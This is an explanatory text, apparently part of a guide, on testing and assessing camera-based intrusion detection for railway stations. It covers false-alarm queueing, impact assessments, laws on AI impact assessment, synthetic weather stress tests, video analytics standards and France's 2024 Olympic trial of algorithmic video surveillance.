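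False alarms lengthen the response because a real alert may have to wait behind them. If one operator handles alerts that arrive at random, queueing theory gives an average wait of

$$W = \frac{\rho\, t}{2(1-\rho)}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the day that alerts keep the operator busy. On a dry day $\rho$ is 6% and the average wait is 4 seconds. In rain $\rho$ is 38.5% and the wait is 38 seconds, more than twice the limit for the alert to appear at all. Alerts caused by rain probably come in bursts, which would make the waits longer still.

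The claim must also specify results for each condition and each relevant group of people, since an average can hide a serious failure. Suppose 16 of the 20 intrusions happen by day, when recall is 95%, and 4 at night, when it is 70%. Overall recall is (15.2 + 2.8) / 20, the promised 90%, but 30% of the people on the track at night go undetected. For a system that detects people, the relevant groups include children, wheelchair users and people lying down. For face recognition, CNIL notes that error rates can vary with sex and skin colour.

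Measuring results by group requires data about the people in the footage, some of it sensitive. An EU amending regulation, in force since July 2026, lets providers of high-risk AI systems process special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The regulation extends this permission to deployers, the organisations that use a system, but expressly does not require them to check for bias. A station can often avoid the problem by filming volunteers who agree to state their age or disability.

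Put together, the invented station's claim might read as follows.

| Part of the claim | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Event | Any part of a person's body below the platform edge, leaving out permitted track workers |
| Operating conditions | The 300 listed cameras, day and night, dry or raining, each within 3 degrees of its recorded direction |
| Recall | At least 85% by day, at night, in dry weather and in rain |
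| False alarms | At most 72 a day for the whole station, on any day |
| Response time | Alert on the screen within 15 seconds of the start of the intrusion |
| Groups | At least 85% recall for adults, children, wheelchair users and people lying down |

The numbers also define a harmful shift at this station as any change that lowers recall below 85% or raises false alarms above 72 a day. According to the National Academies, the Air Force's requirements-driven tests can reveal degradation when performance falls below the required range.

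### Working through an impact assessment

Even an algorithm that meets this claim could miss 3 people and raise 72 false alarms each day. An impact assessment examines how those errors affect people.

The impact assessment begins with everyone the cameras film. At the station, this means passengers, staff, children on school trips and people who shelter there overnight. Most of them will never cause an alert, but they can't easily avoid being filmed, and some may use the station differently because of the cameras. The assessor should record how long the station keeps the footage and who can view it.

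The response to an alert affects fewer people, and who they are depends on what the system is used for. After an alert about a person on the track, staff may stop a train, send a guard or make an announcement, which affects that person, the driver and the passengers on the train. After an alert from a weapon detector, armed police may stop a particular passenger. The assessor should therefore list every action that staff may take on an alert and whom each one affects.

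The harm from a false alarm depends on what people do in response. If the algorithm mistakes a shadow for a person on the track, an operator who checks the alert loses two minutes. If the operator believes it, a train brakes hard and a standing passenger may fall. A false face match can lead staff to act against a particular person. Employees of the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid, for example, followed and searched customers whom the software had wrongly matched.

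The harm from a missed detection depends partly on what the operator changed when it bought the software. If guards still patrol the platforms, an intruder the software misses is no worse off than before. If the operator cut the patrols to pay for the software, it may have been that person's only chance of being seen.

The next step is to estimate how many errors of each kind to expect. If each alert takes two minutes of staff time, the invented control room's 44 alerts on a dry day take about 1.5 hours, and the 277 on a rainy day take 9.2 hours, more than a full shift. With rain one day in four, the average is 3.4 hours a day, so a staffing plan based on a dry-day test would provide less than half the time the station needs.

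Errors reach the public only after a person has acted on an alert or dismissed it, so the estimate has to include that check:

$$\text{false interventions} = N f q \qquad \text{intrusions without a response} = E(1 - rc)$$

$N$ is the number of windows and $f$ is the false-alarm rate. Operators confirm a share $q$ of the false alarms and a share $c$ of the correct alerts. All the numbers below are invented.

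| Day at the station | Share of correct alerts confirmed | Share of false alarms confirmed | False interventions | Intrusions without a response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry | 98% | 5% | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Rain, operators equally careful | 98% | 5% | 13 | 2.4 |
| Rain, operators dismiss more alerts | 80% | 2% | 5.2 | 5.6 |

When fourteen out of fifteen alerts are false, operators may start to dismiss them quickly. In the last row, these dismissals cut false interventions by more than half but leave 5.6 people a day without help, even though the algorithm detects 18 out of 20. The French trial required authorised agents to check each alert before anyone acted on it, and many organisations that run such systems present a similar check as their main safeguard. The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2025), warns that adding a person does not in itself ensure better outcomes.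 An assessor should estimate $q$ and $c$ from trials with real operators under a realistic load. Assuming that operators catch every error would set $q$ at 0 and $c$ at 100%, and the table would show no false interventions.

The assessment should also state in advance what would justify not deploying. One reason is that a simpler measure works as well. The fence in the earlier example prevents 18 intrusions a day, cutting them from 20 to 2. The algorithm also detects 18, but only once the person is already on the track, and it films everyone. With the fence in place, the algorithm would add 1.8 detections, 26 false alarms and nearly an hour of staff work each day. An operator might still want it, because a person on the track can die, but would have to justify the purchase on those figures. Other reasons not to deploy include having too few staff to answer alerts when it rains, and harm that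 falls mainly on people who have no way to complain.

Finally, the operator chooses which outcomes to count in order to test the estimate. The station can easily log alerts, operators' decisions, waiting times and stopped trains, along with the camera and the weather. Misses leave no alert, so the station has to find them in drivers' reports, injury records, guards' notes and samples of footage that people have watched in full. It should also count complaints and, where the law allows, record which groups of people staff acted upon. The estimate of 26 false alarms a day implies about 780 over 30 dry days. If false alarms are independent of one another, the total would rarely fall outside the range from 720 to 835 by chance, so a count of 1,000 would show that the estimate was wrong or that something had changed.

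### What the law requires

Laws on impact assessment cover many of these steps, but few require anyone to measure the system's performance at the site. The table compares four legal forms as they stood in October 2026.

| Legal form | Who must comply | Measured field performance | When to redo it | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies, for high-impact uses | Realistic testing and later monitoring, with no minimum score | Periodically and after significant modifications | Compliance deadline passed in April 2026 |
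| EU fundamental rights impact assessment | Public bodies, private providers of public services, some lenders and insurers | Not required | When its contents go out of date | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| EU data protection impact assessment | Organisations whose use of personal data is likely to create a high risk | Not required | At least when the risk changes | Applies since 2018 |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Federal departments that automate administrative decisions | Not in the form itself, but the directive behind it requires testing and monitoring | On a schedule and when functions or scope change | In force, with the directive amended in June 2025 |

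The US memorandum, which the Office of Management and Budget (the White House's budget office) issued in April 2025, comes closest to requiring a field test. A use counts as high-impact if the system's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that high-impact uses include weapon detection and face identification by law enforcement, tracking private vehicles over time in public places, and safety-critical functions of systems that control physical transit. Agencies must run tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes. If the supplier won't give them access to the model, they can query the system themselves or send test data to the supplier.

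The agency's impact assessment must compare the expected benefit with existing practice and include a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system. A named official must then sign to accept the risk. A change in the conditions or context of use counts as a significant modification if it makes earlier evaluations misleading. Turning a camera or moving the system to a rainier site could qualify. An agency that doesn't follow the minimum practices must stop using the system.

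These duties also have limits. Monitoring is required only "where feasible". An agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements, though the agency must publish a summary of each waiver and its justification. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if that officer certifies them, and then need to follow the practices only where practicable. A pilot is often the first time an algorithm runs on the agency's own cameras, so the exemption often applies when the agency knows least about how well the algorithm works. The memorandum does not cover city police forces or local transit operators.

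Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in SpringLex's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* (2024), requires certain deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe the process in which they will use the system, how long and how often they will use it, which groups it may affect, the likely harms, the human oversight and the response if harm occurs. They must also update the assessment when things change, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Article 27 does not require them to measure recall or false alarms.

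The 2026 amendment moved the start of this duty from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also confirmed that types of system on the market before the new date are generally exempt from the high-risk rules as long as their design stays the same, although the Act sets a separate deadline for systems that public authorities use. The invented station may not need this assessment. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes remote biometric identification, but a detector that reports a person on a track does not identify that person. Article 27 also excludes safety components of certain critical infrastructure.

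A station in the EU would almost certainly need a data protection impact assessment, because Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation requires one for large-scale, systematic monitoring of publicly accessible areas. The assessment must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and safeguards. An algorithm whose alerts are mostly false is harder to justify as necessary, but Article 35 does not require anyone to measure accuracy. Under the AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems will also have to use the provider's information about the system when they prepare this assessment (SpringLex, 2024). Any accuracy figures in that information will normally come from the provider's tests rather than footage from the deployer's cameras.

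The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a scored questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 75. The score places a project on one of four levels, with stricter duties at higher levels. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before launch. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to test data and models for bias before launch, monitor outcomes on a schedule and publish information on effectiveness. Amendments in June 2025 strengthened testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

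The directive applies only to decisions that affect legal rights, privileges or interests. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it covers facial recognition used to select people for extra scrutiny, and pilots whose results affect real people. An alert that sends a guard to a railway track would probably fall outside it. A new use or a different population requires a new assessment, but retraining doesn't unless it significantly changes how the system works. The guide's examples of significant changes don't include a new camera angle or worse weather. Scheduled reviews help here because they happen even when nobody has reported a change. The 2021 directive, since replaced, required an update only when the system's functions or scope changed.

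### The criticism that assessments become paperwork

Critics of impact assessments argue that organisations write them to obtain approval and learn little from them. The Canadian form supports this criticism by telling departments that don't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, where a low score earns no credit. But for questions about risk it rewards ignorance, because a department that never investigated a danger can score lower than one that investigated and found it.

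Promised safeguards can also lower a project's impact level. A project with 90 risk points scores 53% of the maximum, which puts it at Level III, "high impact". If it earns 60 of the 75 points for safeguards, the form deducts 15% of its risk score, leaving 76.5 points, or 45%, which puts it at Level II. Under the 2023 directive, a person had to make the final decision at Level III but not at Level II. A witness who had worked on the directive told Canadian parliamentarians that departments looked for the standard they had to meet, but "that wasn't developed", according to testimony published on openparliament.ca.

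EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, raises a related concern about Article 27 in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026). The amended text lets deployers refer to, or copy in, parts of their data protection assessment, and EDRi fears that this could narrow the new assessment to data protection. The station might then describe in detail how long it stores footage but leave out the risk of passengers falling when a train brakes. This is a prediction, since the duty does not yet apply. Cross-references may also help if they save staff from writing the same description twice.

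South Wales Police had completed the required data protection impact assessment for its live facial recognition. In 2020, in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police*, the Court of Appeal found that the assessment had not properly dealt with the risks to people's rights. The court also found that the force had never satisfied itself, directly or through independent checks, that the software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex.

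The same case supports the reply to the critics, because the force had to put its reasoning in writing, where a member of the public could challenge it and judges could identify what was missing. Without an assessment, the claimant would have had much less to contest. South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police later commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to measure their software's accuracy for different groups.

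Both arguments suggest that the assessment should include predictions that events could prove wrong. A rating of "medium risk" fits almost any number of false alarms. But if the station predicted 26 a day and the control room logs 259, the station's managers have to explain the difference or change the system.

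## Stress-testing before deployment

The invented station now has a testable claim of at least 85% recall and at most 72 false alarms a day. A stress test makes the images steadily worse until the algorithm misses one of those limits, and records how bad the images were at that point. An operator who runs the test before installation still has time to move a camera, add a lamp or plan extra patrols for foggy mornings.

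### Where the test images come from

The most realistic test images are recordings from working cameras in real bad weather, but they are slow to collect. Police Professional's *CCTV image library established* reported that testing CCTV systems in enough places and kinds of weather could take up to a year, by which time the technology was often out of date. Rare events take even longer to record. If the invented station has fog on 5 days a year, its 300 cameras will record about 100 intrusions in fog, or one per camera every three years. Recordings also rarely come with a measure of how bad the weather was. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) notes that real datasets typically lack visibility figures, so a tester can't use them to find the visibility at which detection starts to fail.

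Testers can stage rare events. In the Home Office's footage of a fenced zone, people crawled, rolled, ran in a crouch and carried a ladder. Researchers can stage some weather too. *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes a chamber in Clermont-Ferrand, France, that produces fog with small or large droplets and measures visibility continuously. The tests there used mannequins and a car with its high beams on, at visibilities from 10 to 60 metres. The chamber is 30 metres long and 2 metres high, so it can't reproduce a station camera's view down at someone 100 metres away.

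Synthetic degradation uses software to add fog, noise or raindrops to images that people have already labelled. The labels remain valid, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) points out, unless the software bends the image and the boxes have to move with it. The tester can compare the same scene with and without the weather, as *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) does for drone detection. This avoids the problem in the study by Mahin and colleagues, where the clear and bad-weather images came from different countries and cameras. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, call this use of synthetic data a "probe" because it lets a tester change one thing at a time. However, the software changes only the picture, while real rain also makes passengers put up umbrellas and crowd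 under the roof.

| Source | Cost | Realism | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded field footage | High, because of the waiting and the labelling | Highest, including how people behave | Only what happened during recording |
| Staged events | High for each event | Real cameras and light, acted behaviour | Any safe event, but few kinds of weather |
| Synthetic degradation | Low for each image | Depends on the simulation, and behaviour doesn't change | Any severity or combination the software can produce |

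It makes sense to search widely for weak points with synthetic images first, because they are cheap, and then pay to stage and record the conditions where the algorithm came close to failing.

### A synthetic sweep, step by step

The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) is a free, open-source Python package from the US software company Kitware. In *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, Kitware engineers RichardWebster and Veenhuis use it to test a detector intended for a drone.

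The tester first chooses a risk factor from the operating conditions. Kitware's *Operational Risk Factors in Computer Vision* matches common risks, such as vibration, poor focus, sensor noise and water on the lens, to functions in the toolkit. RichardWebster and Veenhuis chose fog and raindrops.

The next step is to model the physics. Fog simulations commonly use a scattering equation, which extends the contrast formula given earlier:

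$$I = J\,e^{-\beta d} + A\,(1 - e^{-\beta d})$$

$J$ is the brightness of a pixel in clear air, $A$ the brightness of the fog, $d$ the distance to the object and $I$ the resulting brightness. The equation requires a distance for every pixel. A station camera doesn't move, so an engineer can measure the distances to the platform and track once and reuse this depth map for every image. NRTK accepts a depth map and treats the scene as flat if it isn't given one. A single number, the haze factor, sets the strength of the fog.

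The tester then raises the severity and reruns the detector at each level. RichardWebster and Veenhuis applied 30 haze factors, evenly spaced from 0 to 2.7, to one aerial photograph in which the detector YOLO11n had found 5 people, 15 cars, 2 trucks and a motorcycle. They first confirmed that a factor of 0 gave a perfect score, an easy way to catch mistakes in the test software.

mAP50 fell almost linearly as the haze factor rose, reaching zero at about 2.5. Objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels were no longer detected by about 1.0. RichardWebster and Veenhuis concluded that use above 1.5 would require mitigation or further training. If the haze factor acts like $\beta d$ in the equation, a flat scene keeps 37% of its contrast at 1.0, 22% at 1.5 and 8% at 2.5. A person 100 metres away also keeps 22% when visibility is 200 metres.

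This demonstrates the method well but is weak evidence about the detector. RichardWebster and Veenhuis recommend a more comprehensive set of images for real work. They also used the detector's output on the clear photograph in place of human labels, so the score measures consistency rather than accuracy. If the detector missed a car in the clear photograph, missing it again in fog doesn't count as an error, but if it mistook a shadow for a person, losing that false detection in fog does. They say the detector kept finding nearby objects because a depth map put the densest fog at the horizon, but the published code doesn't pass a depth map to the haze function. The detector may have lost the distant objects first just because they were small.

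Their second sweep increased the number of water drops to 275 in 15 steps. The score fell unevenly because it depended on where the drops landed as well as how many there were. They advise repeating such a test with several random arrangements of drops.

The last step is to find where the curve crosses the requirement. Suppose the station's engineers add fog to labelled footage of staged intrusions and get these invented results:

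| Visibility | Contrast kept at 100 metres | Recall | False alarms a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 100% | 90% | 26 |
| 500 m | 55% | 89% | 26 |
| 300 m | 37% | 87% | 25 |
| 200 m | 22% | 81% | 23 |
| 100 m | 5% | 62% | 17 |

A straight line between the results at 300 and 200 metres crosses 85% at about 267 metres. The engineers would test more visibility levels around that point, then check weather records for how many hours a year visibility falls below it. The station needs patrols during those hours.

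This is possible only because the severity is in metres, which can be matched to weather records, unlike a setting such as "haze factor 1.5". *GSRAIN* (2026) also uses physical units, adding between 0 and 13 millimetres of rain an hour to reconstructed street scenes. As the rain increased, the confidence of the detector YOLO26n in one truck fell from 0.63 to 0.41, and at 8.5 millimetres an hour the detector classified the truck as a car. An older detector, YOLOv10n, failed to recognise the same truck even in the original dry scene, so testers need the dry result before they can attribute a failure to rain.

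False alarms fall in the invented table, which would look like an improvement in the control room. A sweep that plotted only false alarms would therefore miss the failure. Published results show a similar pattern. In *FogDrive* (2026), a simulated driving dataset, a detector trained on clear images had a recall of 56% in light fog, 44% in moderate fog and 25% in dense fog. Its precision fell from 82% to 78% and then 69%. These figures imply about 11 to 13 false detections per 100 real vehicles at every fog level, so precision fell because the detector found fewer vehicles. *Beyond Clear Skies* also attributes the loss in performance to missed drones rather than false alarms.

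Checking the detector's scores for the people it missed also helps. If a person's score has dropped just below the alert threshold, lowering the threshold may catch them, but with more false alarms. If the detector draws no box at all, the station needs a better image or a different model. Training on foggy images can also help. In *FogDrive*, it raised mAP50 in dense fog from 0.27 to 0.65, although the training and test fog came from the same simulator, which probably inflates the result.

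### Why combinations matter

A detector can fail under a combination of conditions that it handles separately. Suppose a detector works as long as the ratio of a person's contrast to the noise stays above a third of its clear-day value. Fog that halves the contrast halves this ratio, and so does dusk with a quarter of the light, so the detector works in either condition. Fog at dusk cuts the ratio to a quarter, and the detector fails, which separate tests of fog and dusk would not reveal.

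The number of test runs grows quickly when degradations are combined. Testing five kinds of degradation at five severities, one kind at a time, takes 25 runs. Testing them in pairs takes 250, because five kinds form 10 pairs and each pair has 25 combinations of severity. Applying all five together at every combination of severities would take 3,125.

Computing time is a smaller obstacle than one might expect from these numbers. In RichardWebster and Veenhuis's demonstration, a small detector took 54 milliseconds per image on a laptop processor. At that speed, 250 runs over 1,000 images would take just under 4 hours, and 3,125 runs about 2 days, plus the time to degrade the images. Interpreting the results is harder, because some of the 250 runs will miss the requirement by chance. A station could begin with pairs of conditions that its weather and timetable produce, such as rain at night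 or a crowd at dusk, and use the severities nearest to the point where each condition alone caused failure.

The order in which software adds these effects also matters. Light passes through fog and then through any drops on the lens, the sensor adds noise, and compression comes last. If software adds fog after sensor noise, the fog fades the noise along with the scene, which doesn't happen in a real camera.

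Two conditions that affect models in the same way can both be worth testing, because similar scores can have different causes and need different fixes. *CrowdCC* (2026), a test of crowd-counting models, kept all its types of image damage for this reason, even though some of them ranked the models similarly. Blur at the station could come from a dirty camera dome, which needs cleaning, or from vibration, which needs a stiffer bracket.

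### How well synthetic results predict real ones

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models that label every pixel of a street scene, all trained on the same set of ordinary driving images. They tested the models on real photographs of fog, rain, snow and night, and on the ordinary images with the 15 kinds of artificial damage from ImageNet-C at medium severity. They then calculated the correlation between the models' scores on the artificially damaged images and their scores on the real photographs. A correlation of 1 would mean that one set of scores predicts the other exactly.

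| Synthetic damage | Real condition | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of all 15 kinds | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic damage is a reliable proxy on average, and even that researchers needn't photograph bad conditions. The second conclusion goes too far, because the share of the variation between models that the correlation accounts for (its square) is 58% for the average but only 12% for fog and 7% for night. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) presents the same comparison in almost the same words, so it is not independent support.

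Correlation also measures whether the same models do well on both tests, not how much performance they all lose. If every model lost twice as much in real fog as in synthetic fog, the correlation could still be perfect. This matters little to a buyer comparing two products, but the station has to know whether recall is above 85%, and it can't work that out from a correlation.

The two worst results have plausible explanations. ImageNet-C's "brightness" makes images lighter, so it does not simulate night. Its "fog" lays a random cloudy pattern over the picture regardless of distance. A simulation that uses distances may predict better, but the standard scattering equation can produce the wrong colours. *SynFog* (2024) compared simulated images with photographs of a colour chart in a real fog chamber. As the fog thickened, the equation did not reproduce the changes in the photographs' colours,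 but a simulation of the light, the fog and the camera did. The experiment did not test a detector.

A realistic-looking image isn't necessarily a good test. Agnihotri and colleagues' synthetic snow looked different from real snow, yet it predicted best. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), people preferred the study's fog to that of an older dataset in 93% of 440 comparisons, but the study rightly treats the effect on detectors as a separate question. *CrowdCC* goes further by using two image statistics each for rain and snow to keep every severity within the range measured in real photographs, but cautions that this doesn't establish that models would rank the same in real weather. Simulations can also leave out effects that matter to a detector. Many draw rain as streaks in the air but omit the reflections of lamps and people on a wet platform. *Rain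 Beyond Streaks* (2026) adds such reflective surfaces at ten intensities.

Most of these comparisons use driving scenes, and none uses a fixed camera in a station. The operator should therefore treat 267 metres as an estimate and check it against real footage. Even a few dozen staged intrusions in real fog would show whether the synthetic curve is badly wrong. If recall in that fog is well below the curve, the operator should raise the limit above 267 metres.

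### Standard tests for video analytics

Britain's Home Office built the i-LIDS library of test footage to replace a year of field trials. The rules barred manufacturers from using the public test footage to configure their systems. Products that did well on the secret evaluation footage went into a catalogue for government buyers, and the best could carry the i-LIDS logo.

The logo was good evidence that the software could work when its manufacturer set it up carefully. But Home Office staff did not publish the pass marks, so a buyer couldn't tell what recall a listed product had achieved. Manufacturers tuned a separate channel for each camera view, and the fenced-zone test had only two views. Officials also ignored all events and alarms in the first five minutes of each sequence, which gave the software time to adapt to the scene. At a real station, missed events and false alarms matter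 as soon as a camera restarts. After the library closed to new users in 2014, a private testing organisation called BRE continued to offer evaluations commercially, according to the Centre for Applied Science and Technology's *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems*.

While the international standard was still a draft, the trade publication IFSEC Global reported that buyers elsewhere had no standard for comparing products and that some products failed to meet expectations. The IEC published that standard, IEC 62676-6, in February 2026. It separates "core" capabilities, such as classifying an object or detecting that it has stopped, from "complex" ones that combine them, such as detecting loitering or an abandoned bag. Testers can measure either kind at each degree of difficulty, including indoors, outdoors and at night. The standard also includes a test of whether the software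 detects an abnormal video signal, such as when someone covers a lens.

CENELEC, the European electrical standards body, approved the IEC text without changes in March 2026. Its members must adopt the text nationally by 30 April 2027 and withdraw conflicting standards by 30 April 2029. Products tested under older national schemes will therefore remain on sale for some time.

The IEC leaves product certification to independent bodies, so a brochure with the claim "tested to IEC 62676-6" should include the name of the body, the capability tested, the degree of difficulty and the score. Even with these details, a pass applies only to the test footage and settings. It doesn't establish recall on the station's cameras, precision at the station's rate of intrusions, or how operators will respond to alerts.

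### Common faults in pre-deployment tests

Some tests use vendor-supplied footage. Even an honest vendor may have picked cameras that suit the software. A buyer can instead record several days of video on cameras like its own, have people label the footage, and send it to the vendor without the labels. The vendor returns a list of alert times, and the buyer scores them against the labels.

Reusing that footage to compare versions of an algorithm can make the best one look more accurate than it is. Suppose a vendor submits 20 versions, each with a true recall of 85%, and the buyer tests each on the same 100 staged intrusions. If the versions make their errors independently, the highest score will average about 91% by luck alone. Real versions share many errors, so the effect is usually smaller, but the buyer should still hold back some footage and use it once, on the version it intends to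 buy.

An average can hide poor performance in one condition, as with the station's night-time intrusions. If a tenth of events occur in fog, an algorithm that misses all of them but detects 95% of the rest still has an overall recall of 85.5%. The test report should give the result for each condition, starting with the worst. Agnihotri and colleagues found that a model's worst score on synthetic damage tracked its real performance slightly better than its average score did.

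Finally, many tests feed clean images straight to the model and leave out the compression and the network. *Operational Risk Factors in Computer Vision* lists compression artefacts, unstable frame rates and interrupted feeds as risks, but Kitware doesn't pair any of them with a function in the toolkit, so a tester who works only from those pairings will skip them. To cover them, the engineers can use ordinary video tools to encode the degraded footage at the data rate the station's cameras will use, send it over the station's own network at a busy hour, and drop or freeze some frames. This step is especially important at night, because image noise takes a lot of data to encode and leaves an encoder with a fixed data rate less for the outline of a person. The test should score the alerts that reach the operator's screen, including whether they arrive within the 15 seconds stated in the claim.

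## Trying the system on its own cameras

Even a thorough stress test leaves out the buyer's own cameras, staff and passengers. A site trial runs the algorithm on live video in the place where it will be used, before anyone relies on it. France held a large one around the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games. The main account is *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), by the Comité d'évaluation, a committee of members of parliament, specialists in data protection and technology, and representatives of the organisations that used the software. The report is useful to anyone planning a trial because it is frank about what went wrong.

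### The French trial of 2024

A law of 19 May 2023 allowed software to analyse security video in real time until 31 March 2025. It covered sports, recreational and cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people, the areas around them and the public transport serving them. The law banned facial recognition and other biometric identification. The software could only draw a person's attention to an event, and nobody could make a decision about an individual based on an alert alone. A prefect, who represents the state locally, had to authorise each use, for a month at most.

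A decree listed the eight types of event that the software could look for. The committee judged its technical performance on them as follows.

| Event type | Committee's judgement |
| --- | --- |
| Person or vehicle in a forbidden or sensitive zone | Broadly satisfactory |
| Person or vehicle going the wrong way | Broadly satisfactory |
| Too high a density of people | Broadly satisfactory |
| Crowd movement | Uncertain |
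| Abandoned object | Very uneven |
| Weapon | Variable, and tested only in Cannes |
| Fire | Very unsatisfactory |
| Person on the ground after a fall | Very unsatisfactory |

Four organisations took part: the Paris police headquarters, the national railway SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes. Between April and December 2024 they used the software at 33 events in about 70 places, with about 800 cameras at the peak. SNCF and RATP each analysed video from up to 300 cameras at once and looked only for intrusions, crowd movements, high density and abandoned objects.

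The interior ministry chose the suppliers for everyone. France's national metrology laboratory, LNE, tested five products on footage that the ministry had made for the purpose. Measured performance counted for 36.67% of the final mark and price for 40%. The ministry wanted to try several products, so it divided the contract by region and let no company come first in more than one. But nearly all the sites turned out to be in and around Paris. Wintics supplied the police, SNCF and RATP. Videtics supplied only Cannes, and nobody used the third company's software. Cannes therefore differed from the other sites in both software and location, and the trial can't show which of the two explains the results there.

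### Setting up the sites

The tender had ruled out software that keeps learning from a site's footage, so configuring the software for each camera was the main way to adapt the algorithm to a station or street. The Comité d'évaluation found that operators had to repeat this configuration because changes in weather, passenger numbers and building works exposed new problems.

Operators had little time to set up the software. The police held their early set-up sessions at events lasting less than three days. SNCF initially had nearly two weeks before each event. RATP had ten days before the Olympics and used 830 cameras during them, swapping groups of 250 to 300 every two or three days. If none of those cameras had been set up before, it had to set up an average of 83 a day. In Cannes, an interior ministry official had to be present during set-up, which limited it to four days before the film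 festival. The law also allowed the software to run only to protect a real event, so operators could not spend a quiet month adjusting it beforehand.

They also left out cameras that turn or zoom, since a detection zone drawn for one view is wrong for another. Cannes had 997 cameras, most of them movable, and used 17 that were fixed or that staff could hold still. This was sensible, but it makes the results weak evidence of how the software would work on the rest of the network.

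### Why results differed from the laboratory's

Camera position was one of the main causes. Street cameras are often mounted high to protect them from theft and damage, which made it hard for the police to count people in dense groups. Cameras very close to a crowd also did worse, because they showed only parts of bodies. RATP's cameras hang about 2.5 to 2.7 metres above the floor, and the software generally worked better in metro and station corridors than in the open. The committee suggests camera position may explain this, although corridors also have steadier light and no rain.

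Perspective caused many of the early false alarms. When someone stands on a platform, their head and chest can overlap the track in the image, so the software may report a person on the track. SNCF also had trouble at first separating trains from the forbidden zone, so the software counted passengers getting on and off as intruders. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the Olympic rowing venue, the police watched a closed riverbank, and moving branches, animals and insects set off alerts.

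Operators set up their cameras in fine weather before the Games, which opened in heavy rain. Detection of some event types got worse, and staff had to switch off certain cameras for a while. At the Gare du Nord station in Paris, the software flagged puddles as abandoned objects, as well as furniture brought in for the Games after the set-up. The software was meant to work at night with infrared, but the police found it much less effective then.

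Some cameras were moved after set-up by a knock, vandalism or maintenance, which caused false alarms and misses until somebody set them up again. Other cameras sent their video over the 4G mobile network, which sometimes delivered too few frames per second for the algorithm to work properly. A large crowd uses the same network, so a 4G camera may fail when the operator most needs it. At the Stade de France, where 4G was saturated, the police used spare optical fibre instead. In Cannes, when the video of a slow or turning vehicle cut out and came back, the software could not tell whether the vehicle was going the wrong way.

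Most of these causes were foreseeable, and LNE could have tested for some of them by adding rain or dropping frames, but not for the extra furniture at the Gare du Nord. The law required a test phase in conditions similar to real use, but the committee still found that results in the field differed from those in the laboratory.

### What the operators counted

The table gives the operators' own counts.

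| Operator and event type | Alerts | Correct | False | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RATP, intrusion | 1,546 | 1,222 | 324 | 79% precision |
| RATP, density | 346 | 305 | 41 | 88% precision |
| RATP, abandoned objects | 193 | 42 | 151 | 22% precision |
| SNCF, abandoned objects | 270 | 102 | 168 | 38% precision, 21 alerts useful |
| Cannes film festival, all types | 37,194 | – | – | 25,639 handled, none needing an officer on site |

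During the 13-day festival in Cannes, 17 cameras together raised an alarm about every 30 seconds, day and night, which overwhelmed the one officer on each shift. Even without a break, that officer would have had 44 seconds for each of the 25,639 alarms handled, and another 11,555 went unhandled. Many alarms were probably repeats of the same event. SNCF's existing staff could answer the 989 alerts that about 300 cameras raised during the Olympics.

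Several operators had set their thresholds to keep the number of alerts down, so a low number isn't necessarily a good result. A common density setting triggered an alert when more than ten people were packed more tightly than five per square metre, and it produced no alerts at the Cannes festival. RATP set the speed threshold for crowd movements so high that it had no alerts during the Olympics, though it had recorded one earlier, at a Taylor Swift concert. SNCF reported 100% precision for density during the Games, but this was based on five gatherings. A buyer can't tell from these figures whether the software would detect a dangerous crowd.

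Few alerts led to action. SNCF staff issued one official report, after the software detected someone in a tunnel closed to the public. Another alert at the Gare du Nord led to the arrest of a person who had been on the Eurostar tracks. RATP issued no reports, and the Cannes police made no arrests from alerts. Arrests are a poor measure of a system meant to keep people safe, since getting someone off the track matters whether or not the police arrest them. The software was also less needed during the Olympics because of the heavy police presence. The Comité d'évaluation found it more useful at ordinary events and at Vaires-sur-Marne, where it monitored an area closed to the public.

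### Technical and operational false alarms

Operators disagreed about what counts as a false alarm, and the committee separated two cases. A technical false alarm is a mistake about the image, such as reporting a puddle as a bag. An operational false alarm is an alert that matches the settings but is no use to staff, such as one about a maintenance worker who is allowed on the track.

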